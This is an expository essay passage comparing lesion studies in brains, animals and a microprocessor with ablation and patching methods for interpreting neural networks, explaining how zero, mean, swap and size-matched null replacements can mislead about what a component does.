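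Restoring B does not show whether A carried any information. In a contrasting network, A carries the signal itself, writing 7 when s = 1 and 5 when s = 0, and B outputs max(0, A − 5). Each cell in the table gives the output for s = 1, then for s = 0.

| Intervention | A always writes 5 | A carries the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A set to zero | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A set to zero, B's normal output restored | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
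| A held at its mean | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A's value taken from the other input | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

Zeroing A and restoring B give the same results in both networks. Replacing A's value with its value from the other input distinguishes them, because the swap changes nothing if A always writes 5 but makes the network give the other input's answer if A carries the signal. Mean ablation also distinguishes them here, but it does so by giving B a 6, which A never writes on a real input.

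Restoring B's normal output cannot separate the networks because that output already contains the finished result, as does the output of a late head that only relays an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that look the same under ordinary patching. A may affect the network's output only through B, or it may do so directly while B reads A and boosts or dampens the signal. Experimenters tell these apart with path patching, which changes A's value along one connection and leaves it unchanged everywhere else.

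The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of layers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that in a residual network with two layers, the input can reach the output in four ways: directly, through either layer alone, or through both. They used path patching on a two-layer transformer to test the simplest account of induction, the copying behaviour described earlier. The routes in that account explained 28.2% of the effect, and a first revision with more routes explained 48.6%. Much of the effect therefore took routes that neither version included, even though the network was tiny and researchers thought they understood the behaviour.

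Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, turn the comparison between swapping and zeroing into a measurement. They replace a component's output with its output on a similar prompt, and separately with zero, and record how far each change moves the logit difference Y:

swap index = average of (Y − Y_swap)² / (2 × variance of Y)

zero index = average of (Y − Y_zero)² / (2 × variance of Y)

If the swap index is larger, wrong content does more harm than no content, and they call the component a content channel. If the zero index is larger, they call it a substrate, something the computation needs regardless of the input. In the toy network, if Y is B's output and s is 0 and 1 equally often, the constant A has a swap index of 0 and a zero index of 1, so it is a substrate.

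The difference between the indices can be misleading. If A carries all of the signal and the other input is drawn at random, both indices are 1 and their difference is 0. The swap index alone is better evidence about information than the difference is.

Guo and colleagues found that zero ablation underestimates the importance of the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small. Given "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model correctly continues with "Yahoo". When they replaced this layer's output at the last position with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from the model's top prediction to its 95th. Over 500 pairs of factual prompts, the layer's swap index was 2.31 times its zero index. Zero ablation ranked the layer ninth of the model's 24 attention and MLP layers, while the swap-based method ranked it first. The error was the opposite in the toy network, where zeroing made an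 uninformative component look vital.

They then tested what information the layer carries. The swap index fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the two prompts shared a relation, such as "is a citizen of", but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. So at that position the layer mostly carries information about the relation, and much less about the subject.

Guo and colleagues also tested how the swap reached the output. They left the wrong value in the first MLP layer and restored the late layers' normal outputs, which removed 82% of the swap's effect. Most of the effect had therefore passed through the late layers rather than directly along the residual stream.

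A swap inserts wrong information as well as removing the right information, so a large swap effect does not mean that the network depends heavily on the component's information. Li and Janson measured the difference on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best possible constant did only 17.7% as much damage as replacing it with the output on a random prompt. A swap effect does show that the component's output varies with the input and that the rest of the network responds to that variation.

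### Skulls and residual streams

In a patient, a lesion can affect distant structures by stretching or squeezing them inside the skull. A network has no such mechanical effects, but damage still spreads through the residual stream, because removing A changes the input to every later component.

Normalisation spreads the damage further, even between components that write to separate parts of the stream. Suppose the stream holds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and normalisation rescales it to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). If an experimenter deletes the component that wrote the 4, the vector becomes (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0). The first number has risen from 0.6 to 1, although the component that wrote it is intact. This is the closest thing in a transformer to raised pressure in the skull, since it affects every signal regardless of content. However, the damage spreads only forward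 through the network, whereas pressure in a skull pushes in every direction. Ablating a component in layer 8 cannot affect layer 3 while the network processes a given text.

Another difference is that destroyed brain tissue sends no signal, whereas a network component set to zero still passes a value to the rest of the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero an arbitrary value and says there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. The choice of replacement sometimes matters less than it did in the toy network. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the components that its method had identified as necessary, the results under zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points.

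In most respects the experimenter has the easier job. Doctors have to work with the lesions that disease causes, and cannot move a tumour to see whether the double vision persists. Von Monakow observed that patients' symptoms also change over time, partly because the brain compensates. An experimenter can ablate any component, repeat the ablation on thousands of inputs, undo it exactly and try another replacement value. The weights stay fixed throughout, so no slow recovery confuses the results, although later components can compensate immediately. Doctors also cannot run the swap test, which would require giving a patient's frontal lobe the activity it had at another moment.

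Doctors have a great advantage over experimenters because they can check a claim against established anatomy. Anatomists have followed the sixth nerve from the brain stem to its muscle, so a claim that the frontal lobe does this nerve's work would contradict what they already know. An experimenter knows a network's wiring completely, and in the toy network could read off that A is constant. But the wiring of GPT-2 small consists of over a hundred million numbers, and an experimenter can know them all and still not know much about what a given head is for. If an ablation picks out the wrong head, the experimenter usually has no established knowledge that contradicts the result.

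Guo and colleagues could check their method against earlier studies. Among the heads in the last three layers, it ranked highest one that those studies had linked to factual recall. The agreement is reassuring, but the earlier studies also relied on interventions inside networks, so it is weaker support than a dissection would be.

The sixth nerve serves the same muscle whatever the patient is looking at, but a network component's role can change with the task, which may also make it hard to build up an anatomy of networks. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer was a content channel when the model recalled facts and a substrate when it worked out who received the bottle of milk.

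Frisch and Métraux describe a patient with cerebellar damage whom the neurologist Kurt Goldstein filmed in the 1920s. Asked to point repeatedly at a spot in front of him with his eyes closed, the man drifted to the right. When he raised his left arm at the same time, he drifted to the left. Goldstein concluded that a symptom depends partly on how the examiner tests for it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues apply the same caution to networks. They define a behaviour only on a stated set of inputs, so a localisation found on one set is not, by itself, evidence about another.

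## Lesion experiments that misplaced a function in brains and in a microprocessor

Lesion-deficit inference is easiest to check when researchers have a second source of information about the function. Researchers have recorded from other regions after the damage, added a second lesion, simulated the deficits, and studied a device whose wiring they already understood. Each time, they found that inferring a function's location from the effects of a lesion can give the wrong place.

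### Diaschisis

Nineteenth-century physicians suspected that a brain injury could temporarily disable regions it had not destroyed, and they could attribute this to swelling, pressure or changes in blood flow. Von Monakow added that a healthy region may stop working simply because it no longer receives signals from the injured one. According to Tataranu, he first discussed the idea in 1897, named it diaschisis in 1902 and was still revising it in 1914. He expected the effect to wear off without treatment.

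Compression affects whatever tissue lies in the way of a shifting brain, whereas diaschisis follows nerve fibres and needs no force. Tataranu notes that diaschisis is clearest after a sudden injury and faint or absent when a lesion grows slowly, so it is a less likely explanation for Tataranu's patient, whose symptoms had worsened over about four months. Diaschisis is closer than compression to what happens in an artificial network.

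The most studied form is crossed cerebellar diaschisis, which Baron and colleagues first described in 1981. Each half of the cerebral cortex sends excitatory signals through a relay in the brain stem to the opposite half of the cerebellum. After a stroke in the left hemisphere, the right half of the cerebellum often uses less energy and receives less blood, even though the stroke did not damage it. *Cerebellar Blood Flow and Gene Expression in Crossed Cerebellar Diaschisis* attributes this mainly to the loss of the excitatory signals.

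Jia, Sheng and Naeije (2025), in *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke*, pooled 66 studies covering 3,021 patients whose strokes came from blocked arteries. They estimate that 53% of such patients have diaschisis and 49% have the crossed cerebellar form. Diaschisis is therefore common, but the pooled figure is imprecise. The rate depends heavily on the type of scan, from 28% with one MRI method to 67% with another, and single studies have reported rates from 16% to 91%. The patients' age made no measurable difference and the severity of the stroke only a modest one, which fits the view that diaschisis depends mainly on which connections the stroke has cut.

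Reduced blood flow in a region does not prove that the reduction causes symptoms. Carrera and Tononi (2014) write in *Diaschisis* that the first imaging studies, in the late 1970s, only partly confirmed the clinical importance of von Monakow's idea.

### Skills that survive a lesion but not a drug

In animals, researchers can test whether a brain region that has lost its input has also stopped functioning. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) chose two areas that animals were known to manage without, and compared permanent lesions of each area with sudden, temporary silencing.

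Otchy and colleagues studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, each with its own precise paw movements. In an earlier study, rats that had lost their motor cortex could still perform the sequence 5 to 10 days later. Otchy and colleagues injected the motor cortex of five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The rats' timing and paw movements deteriorated badly, even though the drug probably reached much less tissue than the lesions had removed. The team later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after the operation the rat performed as well as ever. In five more rats, stimulating the motor cortex with light for 50 milliseconds also disrupted the sequence, although the same stimulation caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

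The second experiment used zebra finches, whose males learn a courtship song. A region called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and it receives excitatory signals from another region, Nif. The team destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, which sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five birds that received muscimol in Nif usually sang within 20 minutes, but they produced sounds like the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, left the song unchanged, so the effect did not come from the drug leaking into HVC.

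An experimenter who had only the muscimol results would probably conclude that Nif produces the song. To find out what had happened, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, activity in HVC dropped immediately. The birds began singing again after about an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC by the third. Across all 11 birds in this experiment, activity in HVC changed more when the lesion destroyed more of Nif.

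Otchy and colleagues explain the recovery with a simulation in which HVC is a chain of neurons, each of which must reach a threshold to set off the next. Signals from Nif help the neurons reach it. Without those signals, many neurons fall short, and the song slows down or breaks off, as it did in the real birds. When the simulated neurons gradually become easier to excite, the chain runs to its end again without Nif. The team could not exclude other mechanisms.

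This is the toy network B = max(0, 2s + A − 5) with a component B that can adapt. If B stops subtracting 5 after losing A, it again outputs 2 when s = 1 and 0 when s = 0. An ablated language model doesn't slowly recover like this, so in this respect an ablation is like the muscimol injection.

The paper recommends distinguishing between permissive and instructive roles. A circuit is permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information or computation from it, and instructive if it contributes something the rest of the system cannot get elsewhere. Guo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between substrates and content channels. Otchy and colleagues still consider sudden silencing useful, but they warn against equating its effects with the silenced area's normal function, and they suggest permanent lesions as further evidence. The same area can also play both roles.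 Rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever sequence, but not to perform it once they have learned it.

The groups were small, and most measurements were not blind. The explanation is also much better supported in the finches than in the rats, because nobody had yet identified the circuits below the rats' motor cortex that store the skill.

### When recovery misleads

*What can we learn from inactivation studies?* reports an argument that an animal's recovery from a permanent lesion is a hallmark of a permissive area. Experiments on vision show that this inference is risky. According to *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, animals that have lost part of the primary visual cortex cannot at first detect spots of light in the matching part of their visual field, but a month or two later they can. Mohler and Wurtz found that damage to only the superior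 colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, did not impair detection. Damage to both areas left the animals blind in the part of the visual field that both lesions affected.

Neither lesion alone would have shown how much the colliculus can contribute to detection. Another pathway had taken over part of the visual cortex's function, so the recovery does not mean that the cortex had been merely permissive. Animals use their eyes all day, so they get plenty of practice after the operation. Otchy and colleagues chose the lever task and the courtship song because they could rule out such practice between the lesion and the test. Recovery without practice is therefore much better evidence of a permissive role than recovery when practice is possible.

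### A second lesion that undoes the first

The American neuroscientist James Sprague removed the visual cortex and surrounding visual areas from one side of the brain in cats. A cat without its left visual cortex no longer turned towards anything on its right, and the loss was permanent without further surgery. When Sprague then removed the right superior colliculus, the cat began turning to the right again. He published this result in 1966, and other researchers named it the Sprague effect.

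After the second operation, the cat responded to things on its right without its left visual cortex, although the first operation alone could have suggested that it needed that cortex to do so. The left colliculus was intact throughout and could direct the cat to the right, but signals from elsewhere had been suppressing it. Sprague proposed that the two colliculi inhibit each other and that losing the cortex had upset the balance between them. Cutting the bundle of fibres that joins them also restored the cat's responses, which supported this idea.

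In 1989 and 1990, Sprague, Wallace and Rosenquist found that Sprague's explanation was partly wrong. They traced the inhibition to the substantia nigra, a different part of the midbrain, rather than to the opposite colliculus. Fibres from both pass through the same bundle, so cutting it stopped the inhibition but could not show where it came from.

*Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield* reports that reversibly silencing the second site by cooling restored the lost responses in two cats, so the recovery does not depend on permanent damage to that site.

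If the recovery is treated as complete, the results for turning to the right are as follows.

| Left visual cortex | Right colliculus | Cat turns to the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | Intact | Yes |
| Removed | Intact | No |
| Intact | Removed | Yes |
| Removed | Removed | Yes |

Removing one part at a time suggests that the cortex does everything and the right colliculus does nothing. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, is a fairer measure because it averages each part's contribution over the different states of the other part. Adding the cortex to a brain that lacks both parts changes nothing (0), while adding it to a brain with the right colliculus restores the response (+1), so its average contribution is +½. Adding the right colliculus to a brain that lacks both abolishes the response (−1), while adding it to a brain with the cortex changes nothing (0), so its average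 is −½. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies this kind of reasoning to lesions in patients. However, the number of combinations doubles with each part included.

### Damage that follows the arteries

Researchers who study patients cannot choose the lesions. The standard method divides brain scans into small cubes, called voxels, and tests whether patients with damage to a given voxel are more likely to have the deficit. It treats damage to each voxel as independent of damage to the others. But most of the patients have had strokes, and tissue supplied by the same artery tends to die together.

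Suppose that damage to either half of area A abolishes a function, and area B has nothing to do with that function. Ten patients have lost B and the front half of A, ten have lost B and the back half of A, and another twenty have damage elsewhere. All twenty patients with the deficit have damage in B, but only ten have damage at any one point in A. The standard method will therefore find a stronger association with B than with any point in A.

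Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured the size of this error using scans of 581 stroke patients. They used imaginary functions because nobody knows for certain where real ones are located. For each of 90,469 voxels, they treated that voxel as the only location of a function and labelled every patient with damage there as having lost it. They then ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from the voxel to the centre of the region the analysis identified.

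The average error was 15.7 mm, enough to move a function into a different lobe. The errors systematically followed the branches of the arteries, so functions in the cortex tended to shift into the white matter beneath it or towards the middle cerebral artery. Adding patients would not correct these errors, and a second study with the same method would reproduce them.

Mah and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, in which a patient had a 90% chance of a deficit if a lesion covered at least a fifth of a Brodmann area, one of the numbered divisions of the cortex. The average error was 15.9 mm. They then supposed that damage to either area 39 or area 44 causes neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. The standard analysis placed the function mostly outside both areas, with its centre in the superior temporal gyrus, which an earlier lesion study had identified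 as the area responsible for neglect. The earlier study may still be right, but it would have found much the same thing if areas 39 and 44 were the real cause.

The paper argues that errors in real studies can only be larger, because uncertainty about the deficits adds to the error from the lesions. This is slightly too strong, since two errors in opposite directions could partly cancel out, though researchers have no reason to count on that.

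As a remedy, Mah and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to predict the simulated neglect from the pattern of damage across all the brain's voxels at once. It detected the deficit in 80% of the patients who had it, correctly ruled it out in 97% of those without it, and gave the most weight to voxels in the two true areas. This approach needs hundreds or thousands of patients, and its success with two areas may not extend to five. In a reply to critics, *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, Nachev (2014) nevertheless calls such methods necessary for anyone who infers anatomy from strokes, even when the function depends on only one area.

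Experimenters who ablate networks can mostly avoid this problem because they choose which components to damage. They still face it if their tools damage several components together, as happened with the code Huang found.

### A Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip in an early Atari games console and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They lesioned the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

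Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while damaging any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of the 186 would be Donkey Kong transistors and others Space Invaders transistors.

No transistor on the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A transistor can matter for only one of the three games if that game needs an operation during startup that the other two do not. The lesions showed that the game will not start on a chip with that fault, but they did not show what the transistor does. Jonas and Kording think the results would be unlikely to hold for other games.

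The lesions also differed from removals because Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on. A game may therefore have failed because of a false signal rather than a missing one.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that lesions would have been more informative if the experimenters had been able to control the program, for example by making the chip repeat one mathematical operation at every step. Had they known beforehand that processors contain adders, they could also have looked for one. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single operation this way in a brain. Researchers who study language models have more control over the input, but even a simple sum requires a model to read the numbers, add them and produce an answer in the right form.

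Jonas and Kording had advantages that no neuroscientist has, including a perfect wiring diagram and a clean lesion of every part, but lesioning still failed to reveal how the chip works. Comparing the chip to a brain is unfair to neuroscience in some ways. Brains have more redundancy, and losing one neuron usually matters less than losing one transistor. The experiment was also crude, with only three games and one test of success.

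The psychologist Richard Gregory had made a similar argument in 1961, in *The Brain as an Engineering Problem*. If removing a resistor makes a radio howl, it doesn't follow that the resistor's function is to suppress howling. The resistor may set the voltage for an amplifier elsewhere in the radio, which howls when that voltage is wrong. Gregory complained that physiologists made this mistake when they called a brain region a suppressor because damage to it released some behaviour.

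Gregory's point also applies when the radio goes silent. The noise or silence is something the damaged radio does, so explaining it requires knowing how the remaining parts work together. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik also used a radio to make fun of his own field, imagining biologists who shoot metal particles at many identical radios and record which damaged parts go with which faults.

### What a double dissociation rules out

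If damage to one region impairs task 1 and spares task 2, task 1 may just be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. To rule out this explanation, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to region X impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to region Y impairs task 2 but not task 1.

A double dissociation is good evidence that the two tasks do not depend on exactly the same parts. It is weaker evidence about what X and Y do. In the toy network, suppose that a second constant component, D, also writes 5 on every input, and that two components compute the answers to two tasks:

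B = max(0, 2s + A − 5)

C = max(0, 2t + D − 5).

Setting A to zero destroys performance on the first task and leaves the second intact, and setting D to zero does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation between A and D, even though neither carries information about either task. The microprocessor also shows double dissociations if some of its 186 transistors are necessary only for Donkey Kong and others only for Space Invaders.

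Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) reached a similar conclusion in *On Imputing Function to Structure from the Behavioural Effects of Brain Lesions* by simulating the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, the main relay for signals to the cortex. They removed parts of the simulated network, calculated how far activity fell everywhere else, and then applied the usual rules for inferring function from lesions. Every rule they tried, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

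### Why researchers still use lesions

The main alternative to damaging a part is to record its activity, and recordings can mislead even more. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching closely tracked the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they knew the five they presented had no direct role in setting it. A lesion at least shows that a behaviour depends on the part in some way. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus and the surrounding tissue.

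Nobody assigns patients' lesions at random, so earlier, unnoticed strokes may be responsible for part of a deficit. Larger samples help with this kind of problem, but not with the one Mah and colleagues found. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cites a study of nearly 500 stroke patients that linked language deficits to specific places in the right hemisphere as well as the left. It also notes that amnesia can follow damage outside the hippocampus. Researchers now look for a network of connections that the different damaged sites share, so they treat effects at a distance as part of the evidence.

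Suddenly silencing a brain area can make it look more important than it is, because connected regions have had no time to adjust. A permanent lesion can make the area look less important than it is, because other regions may have taken over by the time of the test. If an animal loses a skill under both conditions, that is much stronger evidence that the area matters for that skill than either result alone. Experimenters who ablate a language model usually test only the effect of sudden damage. They could train the damaged model further and test it again, but it might then learn to do the task in a new way.

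Watching what the lesion does to other regions also helps. Otchy and colleagues could explain the finches' lost song because anatomists had already mapped the connection from Nif to HVC and the team recorded from HVC as it failed and recovered. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell drew a similar lesson from a second, much simpler network that reproduced the Sprague effect. They could use lesions to work out which parts of that network contributed to which functions, provided they also knew how the parts were connected and had defined exactly what they meant by a function.

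## When the replacement value does the damage

When an experimenter replaces a component's output, the replacement value can itself disrupt later layers. The network may then lose a behaviour that never depended on information from the component. Of all the ways an ablation can mislead, this is the closest to a false localising sign, because a badly chosen value can disable a distant layer much as the Taiwanese patient's tumour disabled her sixth nerve.

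### How one number rescales the rest

Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so deleting one entry makes the others larger in the next layer's input, as happened with the vector (3, 4). The effect is greater when the deleted entry is large compared with the rest, and some language models contain enormous ones. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the largest entry in the residual stream of Llama-2-7B was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. Only about four entries in 40,000 were anywhere near as large. A vector with one entry of 2,500 and 4,000 entries of 0.2 would have a length of about 2,500, but without the large entry its length would be about 12.6. Deleting that entry would therefore make all the others about 200 times larger in the next layer's input.

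These massive activations barely depend on the text. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 passages, with a standard deviation of only 141. In Llama-2-7B they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues set the activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, and in a separate run set them to their averages. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

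On Wikipedia text, the intact model had a perplexity of 5.47. Zeroing the massive activations raised the perplexity to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same activations to their average values left the perplexity at 5.47 and the accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing an equal number of activations of ordinary size did no harm.

Like the constant component in the toy network, these four numbers barely vary from one input to another, but the later layers depend on them, partly because of normalisation and attention. Sun and colleagues found that later heads attend mostly to the tokens with massive activations and collect nearly the same vector from them every time, so the heads in effect add a constant to the stream. Zeroing the massive activations removes that constant and presumably shifts attention to tokens that would normally have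 received little of it.

Setting activations to zero damages some models much more than others. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing the massive activations raised the perplexity of Mistral-7B from 4.99 to about 26 million and that of Falcon-7B from 10.89 to 109.65, but left that of OPT-6.7B at 10.99. Replacing the activations with their averages was harmless in all three. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse, so an experimenter can't assume that zeroing is safe in one model because it was safe in another.

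They also averaged massive activations at the first token separately from those elsewhere. The two groups differ greatly in scale, so a single average would have been too small for one and too large for the other. When Li and Janson zeroed components of GPT-2 small, they left the first position alone because it held the same padding token in every prompt and so could not carry information about any particular prompt.

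### Register tokens in image models

Besides the comparison of zeros and averages in an image model described earlier, Parodi and colleagues ran a fuller set of controls. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and gives each patch a token. Another token, called CLS, gathers information about the whole picture. Some models have four more tokens, called registers, which correspond to no part of the picture. Designers added registers because networks without them tended to store general information in patch tokens, which spoiled what those tokens recorded about their own patches.

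Parodi and colleagues studied two models with registers, a version of DINOv2 and the newer DINOv3. After every layer, they replaced the registers with zeros, the registers' averages over 5,000 pictures, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers shuffled between pictures. They then measured how well the models classified pictures, matched the same spot in two pictures, and labelled the object in each patch (segmentation). The table gives the scores for the smaller version of each model, in per cent.

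| Registers | Classification, DINOv2 | Classification, DINOv3 | Matching, DINOv2 | Matching, DINOv3 | Segmentation, DINOv2 | Segmentation, DINOv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Zero | 48.4 | 25.4 | 64.3 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
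| Shuffled | 67.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 78.6 | 71.2 | 78.6 |

Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 points, while the other replacements stayed within about one point of the unmodified model on every task. Shuffling is the most informative of them, because it gives each picture real registers from a different picture. If the network relied on information in the registers specific to each picture, shuffling should have hurt its performance. Larger versions of both models showed the same pattern.

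Parodi and colleagues also measured how far each replacement changed the network's attention, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two patterns are identical. In the last layer, zeroing the registers gave a divergence of 0.144 in DINOv2 and 0.177 in DINOv3. Replacing them with their means gave 0.005 and 0.001. The divergence was zero in the first layer and grew with depth. Parodi and colleagues interpret this as damage spreading from layer to layer. That is probably right, but they zeroed the registers again after every layer, so some of the growth may come from the repeated zeroing.

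Two further controls rule out simpler explanations. Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered the small models' scores by at most about one point, so the network can tolerate zeros in most places. Replacing the CLS token with its mean cut classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, so mean ablation can destroy performance. This second result was almost inevitable, however, because the classifier uses the CLS token to make its prediction, and a constant there produces the same prediction for every image.

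The evidence is stronger for DINOv2 than for DINOv3. To check whether the harmless replacements had changed the patch vectors, Parodi and colleagues compared the vectors before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. After mean replacement, the similarity was 0.999 in DINOv3, so the patches had barely changed and it is not very surprising that performance held up. In DINOv2 it was 0.959, a larger change, and classification still fell by only 0.3 points.

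These controls showed that none of the tasks depended on the picture-specific content of any register. Before then, the registers had seemed to have separate jobs. In each model, the register whose removal most disturbed attention was also the one that best allowed a simple classifier to identify what the picture showed. Experimenters would normally find such agreement between a lesion and a readout encouraging. But zeroing a component can do damage that has nothing to do with the information it contains.

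The same objection applies to one of the paper's conclusions. Zeroing CLS lowered the segmentation score by 37.1 points in a DINOv2 model without registers, but by less than one point in the models with them. Parodi and colleagues infer that registers keep the patches from depending on CLS. They may be right, but the evidence comes from zeroing, and the model without registers might have segmented just as well with an average CLS token. Parodi and colleagues also kept the networks' weights fixed throughout, so the content of the registers could still matter during fine-tuning for a new task.

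### Shuffling the push

Replacing a component's output with its mean still shifts the residual stream from its original value. A network may be fragile enough at some points that any shift there lowers accuracy, whatever the component was computing. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, set out to measure how much of the damage from mean ablation comes from this fragility. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers whose later stages combine attention with Mamba mixers, components that scan the image patches in sequence and keep a running summary.

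If a block's output is x and its average output is x̄, mean ablation adds the difference Δ = x̄ − x to the stream. Kousar and Zia compared this with a size-matched null, which adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. Suppose x = (3, 1) and x̄ = (1, 1). Mean ablation adds (−2, 0), which turns the output into its average. The null might add (0, −2), which is a push of the same size at the same place but does not remove what the block computed. For each block they kept one shuffled order across all images, and then averaged the results over ten different orders. The content effect of a block is

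C = accuracy under the null − accuracy under mean ablation,

in percentage points. A positive C means that losing the block's content hurts more than a push of the same size. If C is near zero, the size and place of the push are enough to explain the damage.

In the smallest model, MambaVision-T, the average content effect over 12 blocks and 50,000 images was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Kousar and Zia had decided before the main runs to treat anything within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent to no effect. Mean ablation did significantly more damage than that block's null in only one block, where the difference was 0.19 points.

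Block L2B4 shows how this could mislead an ordinary ablation study. Mean ablation of L2B4 lowered performance by 1.13 points, more than for any other block, so the study would rank it as the most important. But the null lowered performance by 1.29 points. L2B4 ranks first because it received the largest push and sits where the network is sensitive to pushes. This sensitivity varies widely across the network. Pushes of about the same relative size lowered performance by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba mixer.

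Kousar and Zia checked that the test can detect a content effect by running it on two image models that use only attention. Mean ablation did more damage than the null in both, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 in Swin-T.

However, the largest differences in both models were in the opposite direction. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the null caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4. Shuffling can move a large number into a channel that normally holds small ones, which may disrupt the network, so the control can itself cause the kind of damage it is supposed to measure.

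To find out whether this had happened in MambaVision, Kousar and Zia tried a second null, which keeps every number in its place but flips the sign of about half of them at random. The average content effect was again close to zero, at −0.005 points. This null is a weaker test because it leaves about half of the push identical to the real ablation. Using a single shuffle can also mislead. The first block of Swin-T appeared to have a content effect of 1.65 points with one shuffle, but only 0.32 with ten.

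There is an obvious objection to the MambaVision result, which is that its blocks do so little damage that none of them could have a large content effect. Mean ablation of a single block cost 0.34 points on average in MambaVision-T and 0.11 in the largest model, against 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the content effects by the damage. Leaving out a correction for sampling noise, the content share of a model is

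R = √(sum of C² over blocks / sum of d² over blocks),

where d is the accuracy lost under mean ablation. R was between 0.20 and 0.42 in the three MambaVision models, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. By this measure MambaVision is no emptier of content than Swin-T. What sets it apart is how little it suffers from the loss of any one block. DeiT-Small's high share needs some caution too. Squaring C hides its sign, so the first layer, where the null was far more harmful than the ablation, adds to the share as though it showed lost content.

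The MambaVision result also depends on the images. When Kousar and Zia added random noise to them, mean ablation of some early Mamba mixers lowered performance by up to 4.1 points more than the null did. These blocks therefore did something specific on noisy images, although ablating them on clean images had almost the same effect as a random push.

### Removing a whole group

The effect of losing the blocks' content is also easier to see when several blocks are removed together. Removing all six Mamba mixers from MambaVision-T caused a loss of 3.90 points, 3.7 times the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Removing all six attention blocks caused a loss of 20.58 points, 7.0 times the corresponding sum.

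Pushing several blocks at once might do disproportionate damage whatever the pushes contain, especially if they point the same way and add up. Kousar and Zia therefore pushed the same six blocks with size-matched nulls. They used one shuffled order for all the blocks in a stage, so pushes that had pointed the same way still did. The drop was 1.80 points for the Mamba mixers and 7.81 for the attention blocks. The remaining 2.10 and 12.77 points depend on what the blocks compute. Testing one block at a time had hidden most of this because the other blocks of the same type could partly compensate.

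The comparison does not show that attention matters more than Mamba mixers in general, because within each stage of MambaVision, all the Mamba mixers come before all the attention blocks. The difference could come from the type of block or from its depth.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation as a more direct remedy. For a component A, it uses the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with A fixed at a, M),

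where M is the intact network and L measures how far the two sets of predictions differ. They start from the component's mean and adjust it step by step with gradient descent, the method that also trains the network itself. The weights stay as they are.

A component that always outputs the same value carries no information about the input, so all constant replacements delete the same information. If one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from the value it inserts, which is the reason for choosing the constant that does the least. Drawing the replacement at random from unrelated inputs can't do less damage on average than the best constant, because the expected damage is then an average over many fixed values, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

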